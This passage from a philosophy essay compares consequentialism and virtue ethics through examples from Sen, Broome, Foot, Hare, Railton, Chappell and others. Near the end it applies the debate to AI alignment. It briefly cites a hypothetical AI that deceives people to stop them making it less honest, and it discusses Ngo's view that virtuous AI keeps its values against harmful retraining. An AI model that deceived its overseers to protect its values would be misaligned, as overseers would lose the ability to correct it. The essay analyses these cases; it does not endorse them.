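3. Add the rule that an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome.

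Dreier's example is a theory that forbids breaking promises. The consequentializer counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. If the theory forbids promise-breaking absolutely, the consequentializer gives its badness priority over everything else, so that no amount of good can make up for it. This only works if "outcome" has a broad meaning. Utilitarians usually count only what an act causes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually count everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including her motive and the fact that she broke a promise.

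The encyclopedia entry also describes a harder case, in which Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Most people think he shouldn't, even though two broken promises are worse than one. Consequentializers usually respond by giving each agent a separate ranking of worlds. A bystander would prefer that Abe break his promise, but Abe ranks the world in which he keeps it higher because he has a special responsibility for his own promises.

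The same problem can arise within one person's life. Suppose Abe can avoid breaking two promises next week only by breaking one today. If that is wrong too, his ranking has to put keeping today's promise above keeping the other two, and by next week he will need a different ranking. An economist may not mind this, because her agents have their own preferences, which can change. It is more awkward for a consequentialist who began with the idea that everyone should try to make the world better.

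Morality also leaves people some freedom. If you have a severe headache and one aspirin, and a stranger has a mild headache, you may take the aspirin or give it away. Under a single ranking, both are permissible only if they are tied, and then a slight worsening of the stranger's headache would oblige you to give the aspirin away. Some consequentializers therefore use two rankings, one of how good outcomes are overall and one of how good they are for other people. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. Taking the aspirin is better overall and giving it away is better for other people, so both are permissible.

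### Theories that resist

If the recipe works for every moral theory, calling a theory consequentialist doesn't distinguish it from any other. Brown (2011) argues in *Consequentialize This* that the recipe fails for some theories. He defines consequentialism as permissively as he can. An outcome is an entire possible world, and "the good" is just a name for whatever we ought to maximize. His consequentialist claims only that the right acts are always exactly the acts that maximize the good, not that they are right *because* they maximize it.

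Even so, Brown finds three conditions that a consequentialist theory must meet, one of which is agent neutrality. Suppose Abe keeps his promise and Bert breaks his in one world, and the reverse happens in a second. On the common-sense view, each man should, if the choice is his, bring about the world where he keeps his own promise. No single ranking can put each world above the other. Giving each man his own ranking would solve this, but then there would be no single good that both men maximize. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, disagrees with Brown on this condition and defends a form of consequentialism that combines neutral value with constraints like Abe's.

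Another condition is that there are no moral dilemmas. However we rank a finite set of options, at least one has nothing ranked above it, so a consequentialist has to say that some available act is right. But Rosalind Hursthouse thinks that in a tragic dilemma, even the act a virtuous person would choose may be too terrible to call right. A consequentializer can give the same advice as Hursthouse about what to do, but has to call the recommended act right.

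Brown calls the third condition dominance. It has to rule out a conflict that the first two allow, in which a theory's verdicts about different choices can't all come from a single ranking. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave an example of such a conflict in 1993, involving table manners.

### Sen's apples

A fruit basket with one apple left reaches a dinner guest. She would like the apple, but she politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Let *x* be taking nothing, *y* taking the first apple and *z* taking the second.

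| Basket | Options | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| One apple | *x*, *y* | *x* |
| Two apples | *x*, *y*, *z* | *y* |

Her choices violate a consistency condition that Sen calls property α. If someone chooses an option from a larger set, she should also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. Anyone who maximizes a utility function meets this condition, leaving aside ties. The guest's choice from the full basket requires *u*(*y*) to be greater than *u*(*x*), but her choice from the other basket requires the reverse, so no assignment of utilities to *x* and *y* can represent both choices.

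Yet she isn't being irrational. The obvious remedy is to treat taking the last apple and taking one of two apples as different outcomes. If taking one of two has a utility of 2, taking nothing 1, and taking the last apple 0, she maximizes utility both times. She also no longer violates α, because the option she chose from the two-apple basket isn't available from the one-apple basket.

Sen gave another example that needs a different remedy. An acquaintance invites you to tea, and you accept. If he had offered you a choice between tea and cocaine, you would have gone home. This violates α too, but the offer of cocaine changes your beliefs about him, so we can explain your choice without introducing new outcomes. In the apple case, the guest learns nothing about apples or her host from the second apple, which only lets her take one without being greedy.

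### Which differences count?

Redescribing outcomes can make preferences consistent even for people far less sensible than the guest. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome imagines a man called Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing.

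These preferences are circular, which expected utility theory forbids. Maurice can answer that staying at home instead of visiting Rome is one thing, and staying at home instead of mountaineering is another. He then has four outcomes, and they form a perfectly good ranking:

1. staying at home when he could have gone to Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering.

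If Maurice can do this, so can someone whose preferences are circular for no reason. They only have to say that every option changes when the alternatives change. Nobody could then violate property α or have circular preferences, whatever they chose.

Broome's solution is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, but the serial number on Maurice's plane ticket isn't.

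This gives the consistency conditions some content again, but Broome thinks a Humean can't accept it. Humeans usually say people may prefer whatever they like if they are consistent. Broome argues that we can't tell whether people are consistent until we have decided which differences they can reasonably care about. In the guest's case, we have to decide whether the guest can reasonably care about leaving the last apple for someone else. A virtue ethicist would say that this is a question about consideration for others, and that answering it takes some practical wisdom.

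Broome also noticed that choices can never reveal some of these preferences. Maurice can't choose between the first and fourth outcomes on his list, since each depends on what else was on offer. A similar problem affects the utilities, because measuring them requires gambles. To measure how much a nurse values checking on a patient out of concern rather than duty, we would have to offer her a gamble in which a coin toss determines her motive. She might be able to imagine this gamble and have an opinion about it, but nobody could offer it to her.

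### False or empty

If the only outcomes are having an apple and not having one, the belief-preference model makes definite predictions, and the guest's behavior shows that they are false. But if we can describe outcomes in any way we like, we can make the model fit any behavior. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case. Suppose someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that fits her behavior assigns one to exactly that sequence of purchases and zero to every other sequence. We can construct a function in the same way for a nurse who checks on her patient, a nurse who goes home, and an "agent" that never does anything, so being able to construct one doesn't help us predict what any of them will do tomorrow.

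Hurley (2022), in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, uses a similar dilemma to argue that nobody can consequentialize Aristotelian virtue ethics. If the ranking of outcomes omits something the Aristotelian thinks bears on how people should act, its verdicts will differ from the Aristotelian's. If the consequentializer changes the recipe to include everything the Aristotelian considers relevant, the result is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism.

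An economist can take a position between these two extremes by adding "the last apple" to her list of outcomes without adding everything else, and her model can still turn out to be wrong. For example, she might predict that the guest will also leave the last biscuit. She would base this prediction on knowing what politeness is, since the ranking only mentions apples. She would use the same knowledge to predict that the guest will probably take the last apple if the host says there are plenty more in the kitchen.

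Preference models may still be useful, but the dilemma shows that the people who build them must choose the outcomes well, which requires concepts such as politeness and greed. Dietrich and List's model of salience makes this easier to see because it lists the properties that motivate an agent. Politeness could be one of them, but someone still has to say which acts are polite.

### A representation need not explain

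Defenders of the model can reply that they claim only that people choose *as if* they were maximizing expected utility, and never meant to explain anything. Wincewicz reports in *The Aspiring Agent* (2018) that economists answer their critics this way, saying that their models are simplified accounts of economic phenomena, not portraits of real people, and that every science has to leave things out.

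This is a good defence of the ranking as a tool. Someone forecasting how many apples a hotel will need doesn't have to know why guests leave the last one. A ranking with utilities can also help when "be considerate" is too vague. Suppose the guest isn't sure whether the kitchen has more apples. If it does, taking the last one from the basket is as good as taking one of two, so it has a utility of 2. If it doesn't, taking the last one has a utility of 0. Taking nothing has a utility of 1, so she should take the apple if she thinks the chance that the kitchen has more is above one half.

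But a defender who gives up on explanation abandons much of the model's purpose, since Davidson wanted to explain why the man flipped the switch. Two theories can agree about every act and still disagree about why people should do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentializing compares a utilitarian with a believer who thinks that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills whatever produces the most happiness. They agree about every case but would give different reasons why cruelty is wrong. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, considers whether we *should* consequentialize a theory more important than whether we can.

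Economists don't always stick to the modest interpretation either. Welfare economists have traditionally treated a person's welfare as the satisfaction of the preferences she reveals in her choices. Wincewicz points out that governments use such work to design policies for actual people. If a policy is supposed to make the guest better off, it matters whether she left the apple because she didn't want it or because she was being polite.

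### What is a good state of affairs?

Consequentializers have a reason to want a ranking, since it seems that it can never be right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. In "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985), Philippa Foot agreed that this idea is a large part of utilitarianism's appeal, but she doubted that "a better state of affairs" means what consequentialists need it to mean.

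We usually call a state of affairs good from some point of view. Rain may be good for a farmer and bad for a couple having a picnic. Consequentialists need some states of affairs to be better from a moral point of view that is independent of such interests. Foot thought that we do understand talk of morally good states of affairs, but that it comes from benevolence, the virtue of caring about other people's good. A benevolent person who can rescue either five people or one will think it better to rescue the five.

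But benevolence is only one virtue, and justice limits what a benevolent person may do. Brown mentions the familiar example of a judge who could avert a riot by convicting an innocent man. Consequentialists are tempted to say that the world would be better if she convicted him, and so her justice makes things worse. Foot denies that we can make this judgment from outside the virtues. A benevolent judge aims to protect people from riots, but justice has already ruled out doing it this way.

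But we do seem to understand the comparison. Suppose the judge convicts the man by an honest mistake, and this prevents a riot in which a hundred people would have died. Someone reading about it years later might reasonably think things had turned out for the better. Foot can say that this thought is simply benevolence, since nobody in the story has acted unjustly. But the reader may also wish that the judge had convicted him in the version where she knew he was innocent, while agreeing that it would have been wrong of her. Foot has to say that this wish is confused or unjust, but it isn't obviously either.

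A consequentializer could also avoid Foot's objection by defining "the good" as whatever we ought to maximize. He then doesn't need Foot to recognize any ordinary sense of "good state of affairs". An economist doesn't need one either, because she only talks about preferences. But then neither of them can use the idea that made consequentialism attractive, which is that we should avoid worse outcomes. That idea is hard to deny if we already know what "worse" means. If "worse" just means "what we ought not to bring about", the idea is true by definition, and even Foot could accept it.

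Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, relies on ordinary values instead. He thinks the right act is the one that can be expected to promote what is good for everyone, and he counts friendship, respect and justice as goods along with pleasure and health. On this view, other virtues besides benevolence have ends to promote. A just person surely wants fewer wrongful convictions, but it is less clear whether she would frame one man to stop her colleagues from framing two.

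Most virtue ethicists think she wouldn't, because she honors justice in her own conduct instead of trying to maximize it. Pettit argues that she is then promoting a different good, her *own* delivery of justice. That makes her sound more interested in her record than in the victims, but she may be thinking only about what she would be doing to the man in the dock. Pettit's description fits her choice but misstates her reason, just as the "identity loss" in Akerlof and Kranton's model did for the conscientious nurse.

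### Valuing people

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson holds that we basically value people, animals and things rather than states of affairs. She argues that most states of affairs matter to us only because we care about people, animals or things. She adds that there are different ways of valuing, such as love, respect and admiration, and that each calls for different conduct.

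Suppose a mother wants her son to recover from an illness. If she valued only the state of affairs in which she has a healthy son, she wouldn't mind if somebody replaced him with another healthy boy. A theorist can easily correct this by naming the boy in the description of the outcome. Her preference ranking will then be accurate, but it will record only that she wants him to recover, not that she wants it because she loves him.

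Brown's consequentialist can ignore this objection, since she makes no claim about what explains what. Pettit does more to meet it. He says we should make people happy rather than make more happy people, because he thinks the case for promoting happiness comes from concern for people and not for the good as "an abstract quantum". So he and Anderson agree that happiness matters because people matter.

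Pettit also tries to count love and respect among the consequences of an act. Suppose a colleague helps you move into your apartment. If he only wants to win your favor, all you get from him is the help. If he is your friend, you also get something to rely on, because he would have helped even if he had been in a bad mood or you had been less charming than usual. Pettit compares this to air conditioning, which keeps a room at a certain temperature and would have done so even if the weather had changed. He argues that people likewise give each other friendship, honesty and respect by acting from attitudes that would lead them to do the same in other circumstances.

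It follows that a consequentialist shouldn't always deliberate like one. If your colleague has to calculate whether helping you would promote the general good, Pettit thinks he isn't giving you friendship, even if he decides to help. Pettit thinks the colleague can change this, even if people can't choose which motive they act from. He can choose to treat as reasons the things that would matter to a friend, and he can become a better friend over time. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example makes a similar effort when she decides to look at her daughter-in-law again.

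This is a much richer consequentialism than the one Stocker attacked, but it doesn't quite explain what was wrong with his hospital visitor. The dutiful visitor would make all the same choices as a friend, so if friendship is valuable because we can rely on it, he offers just as much of that value. Pettit could say that the friend's attitude is also good in itself. Anderson would agree, and add that it is good because it is directed at the patient.

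Caring about someone also doesn't always mean promoting anything. A widow may keep a promise she made to her dying husband, although she knows it can't do him any good now. We can say that she prefers worlds in which she keeps it, but it is more informative to say that she loved him and gave him her word.

### The same dispute about AI

Some AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, have reached similar conclusions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that "preference" is too thin a notion to represent those values, because it captures that someone ranks one option above another but not why. They contrast it with thick concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, which both describe and evaluate. In their account, people construct preferences by evaluating the options under several such concepts, combining the results if they can, and then deciding.

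Sometimes people can't combine their values into a single ranking. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is likely to be poor, and moving to a country that offers security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that an agent can compare any two prospects. An economist could accept the rest of the account as a theory of where preferences come from. This is a reasonable compromise, but the economist would still need the thick concepts to predict preferences in new situations, as in the example of the last biscuit.

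In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the criticism to markets, companies and governments. They point out that a ranking can't easily record that someone values honesty *because* it enables trust, and that it doesn't distinguish someone who puts her career first out of ambition from someone who does so under social pressure. Economists have tried to filter out choices caused by addiction or poor information, but Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding what to filter out requires a view about what is good for people. Broome made a similar point about outcomes. One method they recommend represents people's values by what they pay attention to when making meaningful choices, which is close to what McDowell meant by salience. They admit that most of this work is still theoretical.

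The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* describes how a virtuous person values something with the formula "promote *x* *x*-ingly". An AI that maximized its own lifetime honesty might deceive people now to stop them from making it less honest later, whereas an AI that promoted honesty honestly would refuse. The essay suggests scoring each act by adding two numbers, one for how honest the act is and one for how much honesty it would lead to in the agent's future acts. Both numbers have an upper limit, and the second limit is lower (say, 10 for the first and 3 for the second).

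| Act | Honesty now | Honesty later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the whole truth bluntly | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Tell most of it now and the rest tomorrow | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Lie to secure far more honesty later | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The agent will act slightly less honestly now in order to be more honest later, but it won't tell the lie, because later honesty can add at most 3 points.

This is a utility function, and the essay concedes that anyone can rewrite any policy as one. It therefore distinguishes consequentialists by the kind of ranking they have. An agent is a consequentialist if changing only whether she performs a certain act, in a complete history of the world, makes little difference to how she ranks that history. By this test, Abe isn't a consequentialist, and nor is a Sanson who minds which man does the killing, although both have rankings. The test is more useful than asking whether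 a ranking exists, because one nearly always does if outcomes are described in enough detail.

The formula still depends on someone being able to rate how honest an act is. It isn't circular if the ratings come from outside the formula, though one reader of *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, an earlier post that proposed the same formula, complained that it was. But a nurse deciding how much to tell a frightened patient tonight, and how much to leave until the morning, would find the rating the hardest part.

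## Whether virtues are approximations for agents who cannot calculate consequences

A consequentialist has a simpler explanation of why the nurse should be honest with her frightened patient. He thinks the right thing to tell the patient is whatever does the most good. But the nurse can't foresee everything a lie might lead to, and she is tired and wants to end the conversation. If she tries to work out the best thing to say every time a patient asks a hard question, she will often get it wrong, so she will probably do more good by being an honest person. On this account, virtues are how agents with limited knowledge, time and self-control come closest to producing the best consequences.

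If virtues are approximations for agents who cannot calculate consequences, that would explain why they suit human beings so well. A consequentialist could accept this view and still hold that only good outcomes ultimately matter. The view also seems to imply that an agent who could foresee everything would not need honesty.

### A standard and a method

The account relies on the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a procedure for deciding what to do. The two can differ even in ordinary matters. The best investment is the one that earns the most, but a saver who puts the same amount into an index fund every month will usually earn more than one who tries to pick the best share every morning. Chappell (2017), in *Fittingness Objections to Consequentialism*, mentions lack of time, misleading evidence, bias and the danger of setting a bad precedent as reasons not to calculate utilities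 constantly.

In *Beyond action*, Ord (2009) applies the criterion to ways of deciding, motives and characters as well as acts. An honest character could then be the best one to have even if it sometimes leads to an act that isn't the best available. Ord argues that the resulting theory captures many of the intuitions that draw people to virtue ethics.

R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) describes two imaginary extremes. The "archangel" has "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge, and no human weaknesses" (quoted in *Philosophers*). He sees all the consequences of his options at once, favors neither himself nor his friends, and does whatever is best by utilitarian standards. The "prole" can't reason critically about morality and relies on the principles he has absorbed. Real people are a bit of both. Hare thought we should mostly live by intuitive principles, as the prole does,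 and think like the archangel when we choose those principles or find that they conflict. According to the London Review of Books article "Moral Thinking", he also believed that ordinary moral intuitions rest on utilitarianism.

McDonough (1992) objects in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education* that everyday principles conflict much more often than Hare supposed, and that people often have no principle ready. The nurse's principles of honesty and kindness may conflict whenever a frightened patient asks her a question. If she has to think like an archangel each time, she will constantly rely on a kind of reasoning that, according to Hare's theory, she does badly. Hare could give her a more specific principle, such as telling patients the truth but letting them set the pace. She would still have to judge whether this patient wants to hear more tonight, and virtue ethicists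 would call that judgment practical wisdom.

### How often a lie has to work

An invented example shows how a policy of honesty can beat deciding case by case. Suppose an agent is often tempted to lie. In 2% of these cases, lying would do 10 units more good than telling the truth. In the other 98%, it would do 10 units more harm. She can tell the two kinds of case apart with 90% accuracy, and she lies whenever she judges it better.

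In 1,000 cases, lying is better in 20, and she recognizes 18 of them. But she also misjudges 98 of the other 980. She gains 180 and loses 980, so her average is −0.8 per case. If she never lied, her average would be 0. With accuracy *a*, her average is

0.02 × *a* × 10 − 0.98 × (1 − *a*) × 10 = 10*a* − 9.8

which is zero when *a* is 0.98.

| Accuracy | Good lies per 1,000 cases | Bad lies per 1,000 cases | Average per case |
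|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 98 | −0.8 |
| 95% | 19 | 49 | −0.3 |
| 98% | 19.6 | 19.6 | 0 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 9.8 | +0.1 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | +0.2 |

Even if an agent is right nine times out of ten about whether a lie would be good, fewer than one in six of the lies she tells are good, because she has far more chances to tell a bad lie than a good one.

This result assumes that good lies gain no more than bad lies lose. If a good lie gained 60, perhaps because a few of them saved lives, deciding case by case would average about +0.1 even at 90% accuracy. The example also assumes that she judges all cases equally accurately. Most people can recognize a murderer at the door asking where their friend is, so a better policy might be never to lie except in an obvious emergency. Finally, the example assumes that lying matters only because of the good and harm it does, which many virtue ethicists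 deny.

It also assumes that she acts on her first judgement. If she knew how rare good lies are and how often she is wrong, she would realize that her judgement in favor of lying was probably mistaken and tell the truth. Chappell makes a similar point about breaking promises. Most people who judge that they should break a generally useful rule are mistaken, and someone with no special reason to think she is an exception should count this as evidence against her own judgement. So a careful calculator would also refuse to lie, but because she distrusts her own judgement.

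### The person who decides next time

Jan Kulveit develops the approximation account in *Deontology and virtue ethics as "effective theories" of consequentialist ethics* (2022). Physicists use "effective theory" for a simplified model that gives useful predictions when the full theory is unavailable or too hard to apply. For example, they often simulate the motion of molecules with essentially Newtonian mechanics, although they have had quantum mechanics for a century. Kulveit thinks consequentialism is like the full theory, and that by its standards limited agents often should not try to compare consequences directly.

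Kulveit's explanation of virtue adds an effect that the lying example left out, which is that an act helps to create the agent's future self, who will make all her later decisions. He thinks this effect is often larger than the act's effect on the outside world. He compares the agent to a driver who takes her car to a mechanic because it makes a strange noise. She doesn't understand cars, so she can't tell the mechanic what to do. She can't even describe the goal properly, because a reckless mechanic could stop the noise by removing part of the brake. Her best chance is to find a mechanic who is careful and honest. People similarly hand over the rest of their lives to their future selves without being able to specify in advance what those selves should do.

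An agent with 99% accuracy gains 0.1 units per case by lying when it seems best, and she tells 29.6 lies per 1,000 cases. If each lie makes her slightly more careless with the truth later, and that carelessness does more than about 3.4 units of harm per lie, she too would do better never to lie.

The comparison with physics has an important weakness. Physicists can work out when Newton's laws fail and by how much, but nobody has calculated what an ideal consequentialist would do over a lifetime and compared it with what an honest person does. Kulveit admits that ethics has no theory that would make this possible, and says that virtue ethics and deontology aren't the answer either. He also dislikes the phrase "naive consequentialism" because it suggests that clever people who spend a few hours on a problem are safe from its mistakes. He says he was most prone to these mistakes when consequentialism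 seemed to him the only sensible theory.

### A budget for moral thinking

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality* (2026), build a formal model of the limits themselves. They represent a moral problem as a network of people or groups and the influences between them. Breadth, *b*, is the number of people or groups the agent distinguishes plus the number of connections she considers. Depth, *H*, is how many steps ahead she looks. In their simplest model, her thinking has to stay within a budget *B*:

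α*b* + β*b*Hᵖ ≤ B

The α term is the effort of keeping everyone in mind, and the β term is the effort of working out what will happen to them. The exponent *p*, which is at least 1, sets how quickly the effort grows as the agent looks further ahead.

Suppose α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 60. With four people and the six connections between them, breadth is 10, and the agent can look five steps ahead. With five people and ten connections, she can look three steps ahead. With ten people and 45 connections, she can't look ahead at all.

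Kanwal and colleagues measure the harm from these limits as "regret", the difference in value between what an unlimited agent would do and what this one does. In their example, a moderator on a social network can punish only two extremists or also punish a third person who connects them to two moderates. If she looks two steps ahead, punishing all three seems better (−0.088 against −0.297). If she looks ten steps ahead, she sees a backlash, and punishing only the extremists seems better (−0.581 against −0.715). That is also the better choice in the long run, so the short-sighted moderator has a regret of about 0.32. A moderator who lumps all three together as "troublemakers" makes the same mistake however far ahead she looks, because she can't punish the extremists without the third person.

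The model then treats ethical theories as ways of allocating the budget. Utilitarians consider many people at moderate depth, while contractualists, who ask whether anyone affected could reasonably object, consider a few people in depth. Virtue ethicists look zero steps ahead, because they did their thinking while forming their dispositions and now just react. This is efficient in an emergency but can go wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

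Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures, and the one of virtue ethics is particularly rough. It fits someone who catches a falling child, but not a nurse with practical wisdom, who may spend an hour wondering what a patient's family would want to know and how they would take it.

A more basic difficulty is that the model defines moral value as the total welfare of a series of states, with later states counting for less. Kanwal and colleagues say they aren't arguing for any particular moral theory, and the trade-off between breadth and depth would affect anyone who thinks about consequences. But an honest act counts in their model only if it changes one of those states. They have assumed that virtue is an approximation to something else, so their model can't be evidence that it is one.

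### One thought too many

Bernard Williams describes a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. The man might think that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this. Williams thought that the man's wife might have hoped for only the first thought, and that the second was "one thought too many".

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes a husband, John, who is affectionate and attentive to his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him for it, John explains that people should help each other when they are well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does. He also gets a lot of satisfaction from it. Anne could reasonably be hurt that he didn't say he did it for her. Moralists who aren't consequentialists can sound cold too. In Railton's similar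 example about duty, Helen nurses a friend through a depression and then tells her that she deserved it after all she had done for Helen.

Railton's solution starts with hedonism. People who want only to be happy often end up less happy than people who care about a spouse or a cause for its own sake, so a sensible hedonist would let himself care about other things. *The Alienation Objection* explains that a "sophisticated consequentialist" is likewise committed to leading a life that actually has good consequences, but isn't especially concerned with thinking like a consequentialist. John can love Anne for herself, as long as he would live differently if this life stopped being compatible with doing the most good.

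Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that this proviso is the problem, because the conditions on which people would continue a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. For example, a colleague who would drop you as soon as you became useless to his career is at best a peculiar sort of friend, even if he is fond of you and never thinks about his career while you are together.

Railton partly answers this by pointing out that all real commitments have conditions. A man can love both his wife and his child for their own sakes, although at most one can come first if their interests conflict. So love can be conditional, but it still matters what the condition is. Anne might accept that John would leave if they made each other miserable. She would be less happy to learn that he would leave if he could do slightly more good across town. A sophisticated consequentialist would rarely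 check whether he could, since constant checking does harm, but checking rarely does not answer Anne's complaint.

### Theories that tell people not to think about them

If people produce better consequences when they don't think about consequences, consequentialism may imply that they should stop thinking about them, or even stop believing the theory. Philosophers call such a theory self-effacing. Stocker's complaint about the dutiful hospital visitor suggests this is a serious flaw.

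Simon Keller argued in "Virtue Ethics Is Self-Effacing" (2007) that virtue ethicists have the same problem. Many of them say that an act is right if a virtuous person would do it in the circumstances. But the patient in the hospital would be no happier to hear the visitor say "I came because a virtuous person would" than "I came because it was my duty". So virtue ethicists also have to advise people not to act for the reason that, according to their theory, makes the act right.

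A virtue ethicist can answer that the visit is right because of what a virtuous person would see in the situation, for instance that a friend is bored and lonely. The visitor can act for that reason without forgetting his theory. But a consequentialist can say much the same, because cheering up a lonely man is a good consequence and the visitor can come for that purpose. Keller's argument therefore removes an advantage that virtue ethicists thought they had.

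Chappell doesn't think self-effacement counts against a theory, since a true belief can have bad effects. But he doubts that consequentialists can dismiss every complaint about character by distinguishing the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure. He asks which attitudes would be fitting if the theory were true, whether or not they would be useful. If only welfare is good, it is fitting to want welfare. If someone with exactly the attitudes that fit utilitarianism would be morally defective, utilitarianism is false, even if it doesn't imply that anyone should become like that.

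Railton's solution fails this test. Chappell imagines a demon who will torture innocent people unless a sophisticated utilitarian comes to want their suffering for its own sake. Her motives adapt to whatever does the most good, so she acquires the desire and saves them. She has done something admirable, but she now has a malicious desire that doesn't fit utilitarianism or any other decent theory.

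Chappell instead separates what motivates a person from what guides her actions. His fitting utilitarian wants each person to do well. Because she has a limited human mind, she needs good habits, sensible expectations, attention to what is in front of her, and a sense of when to stop and deliberate. She pulls a drowning child out of a pond without calculating, and doesn't consider breaking an ordinary promise. Chappell counts a disposition among these guides only if it is useful because of the acts it leads to. The malicious desire in the demon's bargain doesn't qualify, because it is useful only for satisfying the demon.

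This deals with the extra thought, since a husband with such habits would jump into the water without wondering what was permissible. But it doesn't explain why he should save his wife if he could save two drowning strangers instead. Chappell acknowledges that the demand to maximize happiness conflicts with the claim that it is fitting to prefer saving one's own child to saving two strangers. A consequentializer could give the husband his own ranking, with his wife near the top, but then his partiality would be part of the standard and not a shortcut for someone who can't calculate.

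### An agent without the limits

Suppose an archangel takes over the nurse's job. She can identify the good lies perfectly, and she tells all of them and no others. A patient who wants the truth asks her whether he is dying, and she says no. If he knows what she is like, he can't tell whether he is going to live or whether she has worked out that he is better off not knowing, so he can't get the truth from her even though she knows everything.

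A consequentialist can reply that a real archangel would take this into account. She would lie only when the good it did outweighed the harm from lost trust, perhaps to a patient who would never suspect it. Virtue ethicists can still object that she is managing him instead of answering him. Smith's argument about ideal agents supports this objection, because he concluded that such agents must not want to interfere with other people's capacity to know the world. But a consequentialist who thinks that being deceived is bad for people can say that the archangel has counted that harm too.

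A dilemma about becoming a gangster separates the two views better. Will Newsome's *Virtue Ethics for Consequentialists* recommended virtue ethics as "good for bounded agents". A commenter asked whether this was just indirect consequentialism, and suggested testing it with a case where someone can pay for saving the world only by becoming a gangster and cultivating vengefulness, mercilessness and the love of money. She might refuse because she distrusts any calculation that recommends this, or because she expects that a gangster would soon stop caring about the world. Both reasons are consistent with treating virtues as approximations, and an archangel could check whether they applied. If she would still refuse when certain that the plan would work, she values being good for its own sake.

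Many people would think she ought to accept, which suggests that virtue doesn't outweigh everything. But they would probably also think she had given up something precious by becoming merciless. This is hard to explain if mercy was only a rule of thumb, because people don't regret giving up a rule of thumb once they have the right answer. A consequentialist could explain the feeling as habit, since useful dispositions don't disappear as soon as they stop being useful.

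Some people find it a suspicious coincidence when consequentialists say that ordinary honesty nearly always has the best results. One participant in the discussion of *Astronomical Cake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says this is because they think their own intuitions partly come from valuing integrity for itself. The reply is that hardly anyone values integrity enough to refuse to tell a lie to save the entire future of humanity, so these people should be equally suspicious of how well their own view matches their intuitions. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks integrity matters a little, but someone who thinks it matters a great deal, though not infinitely, has less of a coincidence to explain.

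Love is harder to treat as an approximation than honesty. Hare's ideal thinker, the archangel, has no special concern for his friends, and Hare counts such partiality as a weakness. Railton suspects that strong attachments "seem to be part of a considerably more compelling human ideal". An agent with unlimited time might not need patience with a slow colleague. But if a husband loved his wife only because he lacked the information to distribute his concern more efficiently, she would be hurt to learn this.

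### Talking oneself into a lie

A consequentialist and a virtue ethicist may both advise the nurse to be honest, but she may find one kind of honesty easier to keep. In *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), Richard Ngo would rather companies gave AI systems virtues such as integrity and kindness than consequentialist goals, fixed rules or obedience. One of his reasons is that a consequentialist can reason herself into a white lie far more easily than someone with a strong commitment to honesty. He therefore expects AI systems that start out virtuous to keep their values better when people try to train them to cause harm. He also points out that someone who only follows a rule against lying may still mislead people, whereas an honest person tries to make sure others understand her correctly.

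Ngo offers no experiment, but the lying example gives some support to his claim about white lies. In that example, the agent's errors were random, but a tired nurse is more likely to overrate the lies that let her go home. An honest nurse doesn't reopen the question each time, so her wish to leave has fewer chances to influence the answer. Richard Holton defended resolutions in a similar way.

One of Ngo's commenters objects that virtues are easy to reframe. People can tell themselves that attacking an opponent is justice because he has broken his word, or that ruling over another group is benevolence because that group lacks their civilized virtues. The commenter adds that consequentialists have a reason not to distort their view of a situation, because distorting it leads them to do less good. That is true, but someone deceiving herself doesn't know that she is distorting anything. The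 objection works better against justice and benevolence than against honesty. The nurse can usually tell whether she believes what she is saying, and she needs a much longer argument to convince herself that an attack is just.

Other commenters think that people agree about virtues only because the words are vague. They ask whom an AI should be kind to, and what it has a duty to. Another asks whether anyone would want an honest, fair AI that doesn't think hard about consequences to run the air safety agency, when what we care about is whether planes crash. Someone replies that a powerful AI whose only objective was to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes. Both examples are caricatures, since a conscientious safety inspector thinks about crashes all day because she cares about the passengers.

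If people choose new virtues for an AI by predicting their effects, the choice seems to depend on consequentialism after all. One reply is that they should reason about consequences, but only as one method among several, including relying on the processes that produced the virtues we already have. A virtue ethicist could accept this too. A father may teach his daughter to be honest partly because honest people tend to have better lives, and still hope that she won't keep checking whether honesty is benefiting her.

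## Whether the virtuous person is too ideal a model for limited agents

Hare's archangel is a poor model for the nurse because she can't think as he does. Virtue ethicists often raise this objection to consequentialism, but many of them also judge acts by what an exceptional person would do. Rosalind Hursthouse, for example, holds that an act is right if and only if a virtuous agent would characteristically do it in the circumstances. According to Swanton's *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action* (2001), Hursthouse's 1991 version lacked the word "characteristically". She added it later because even virtuous people sometimes act out of character.

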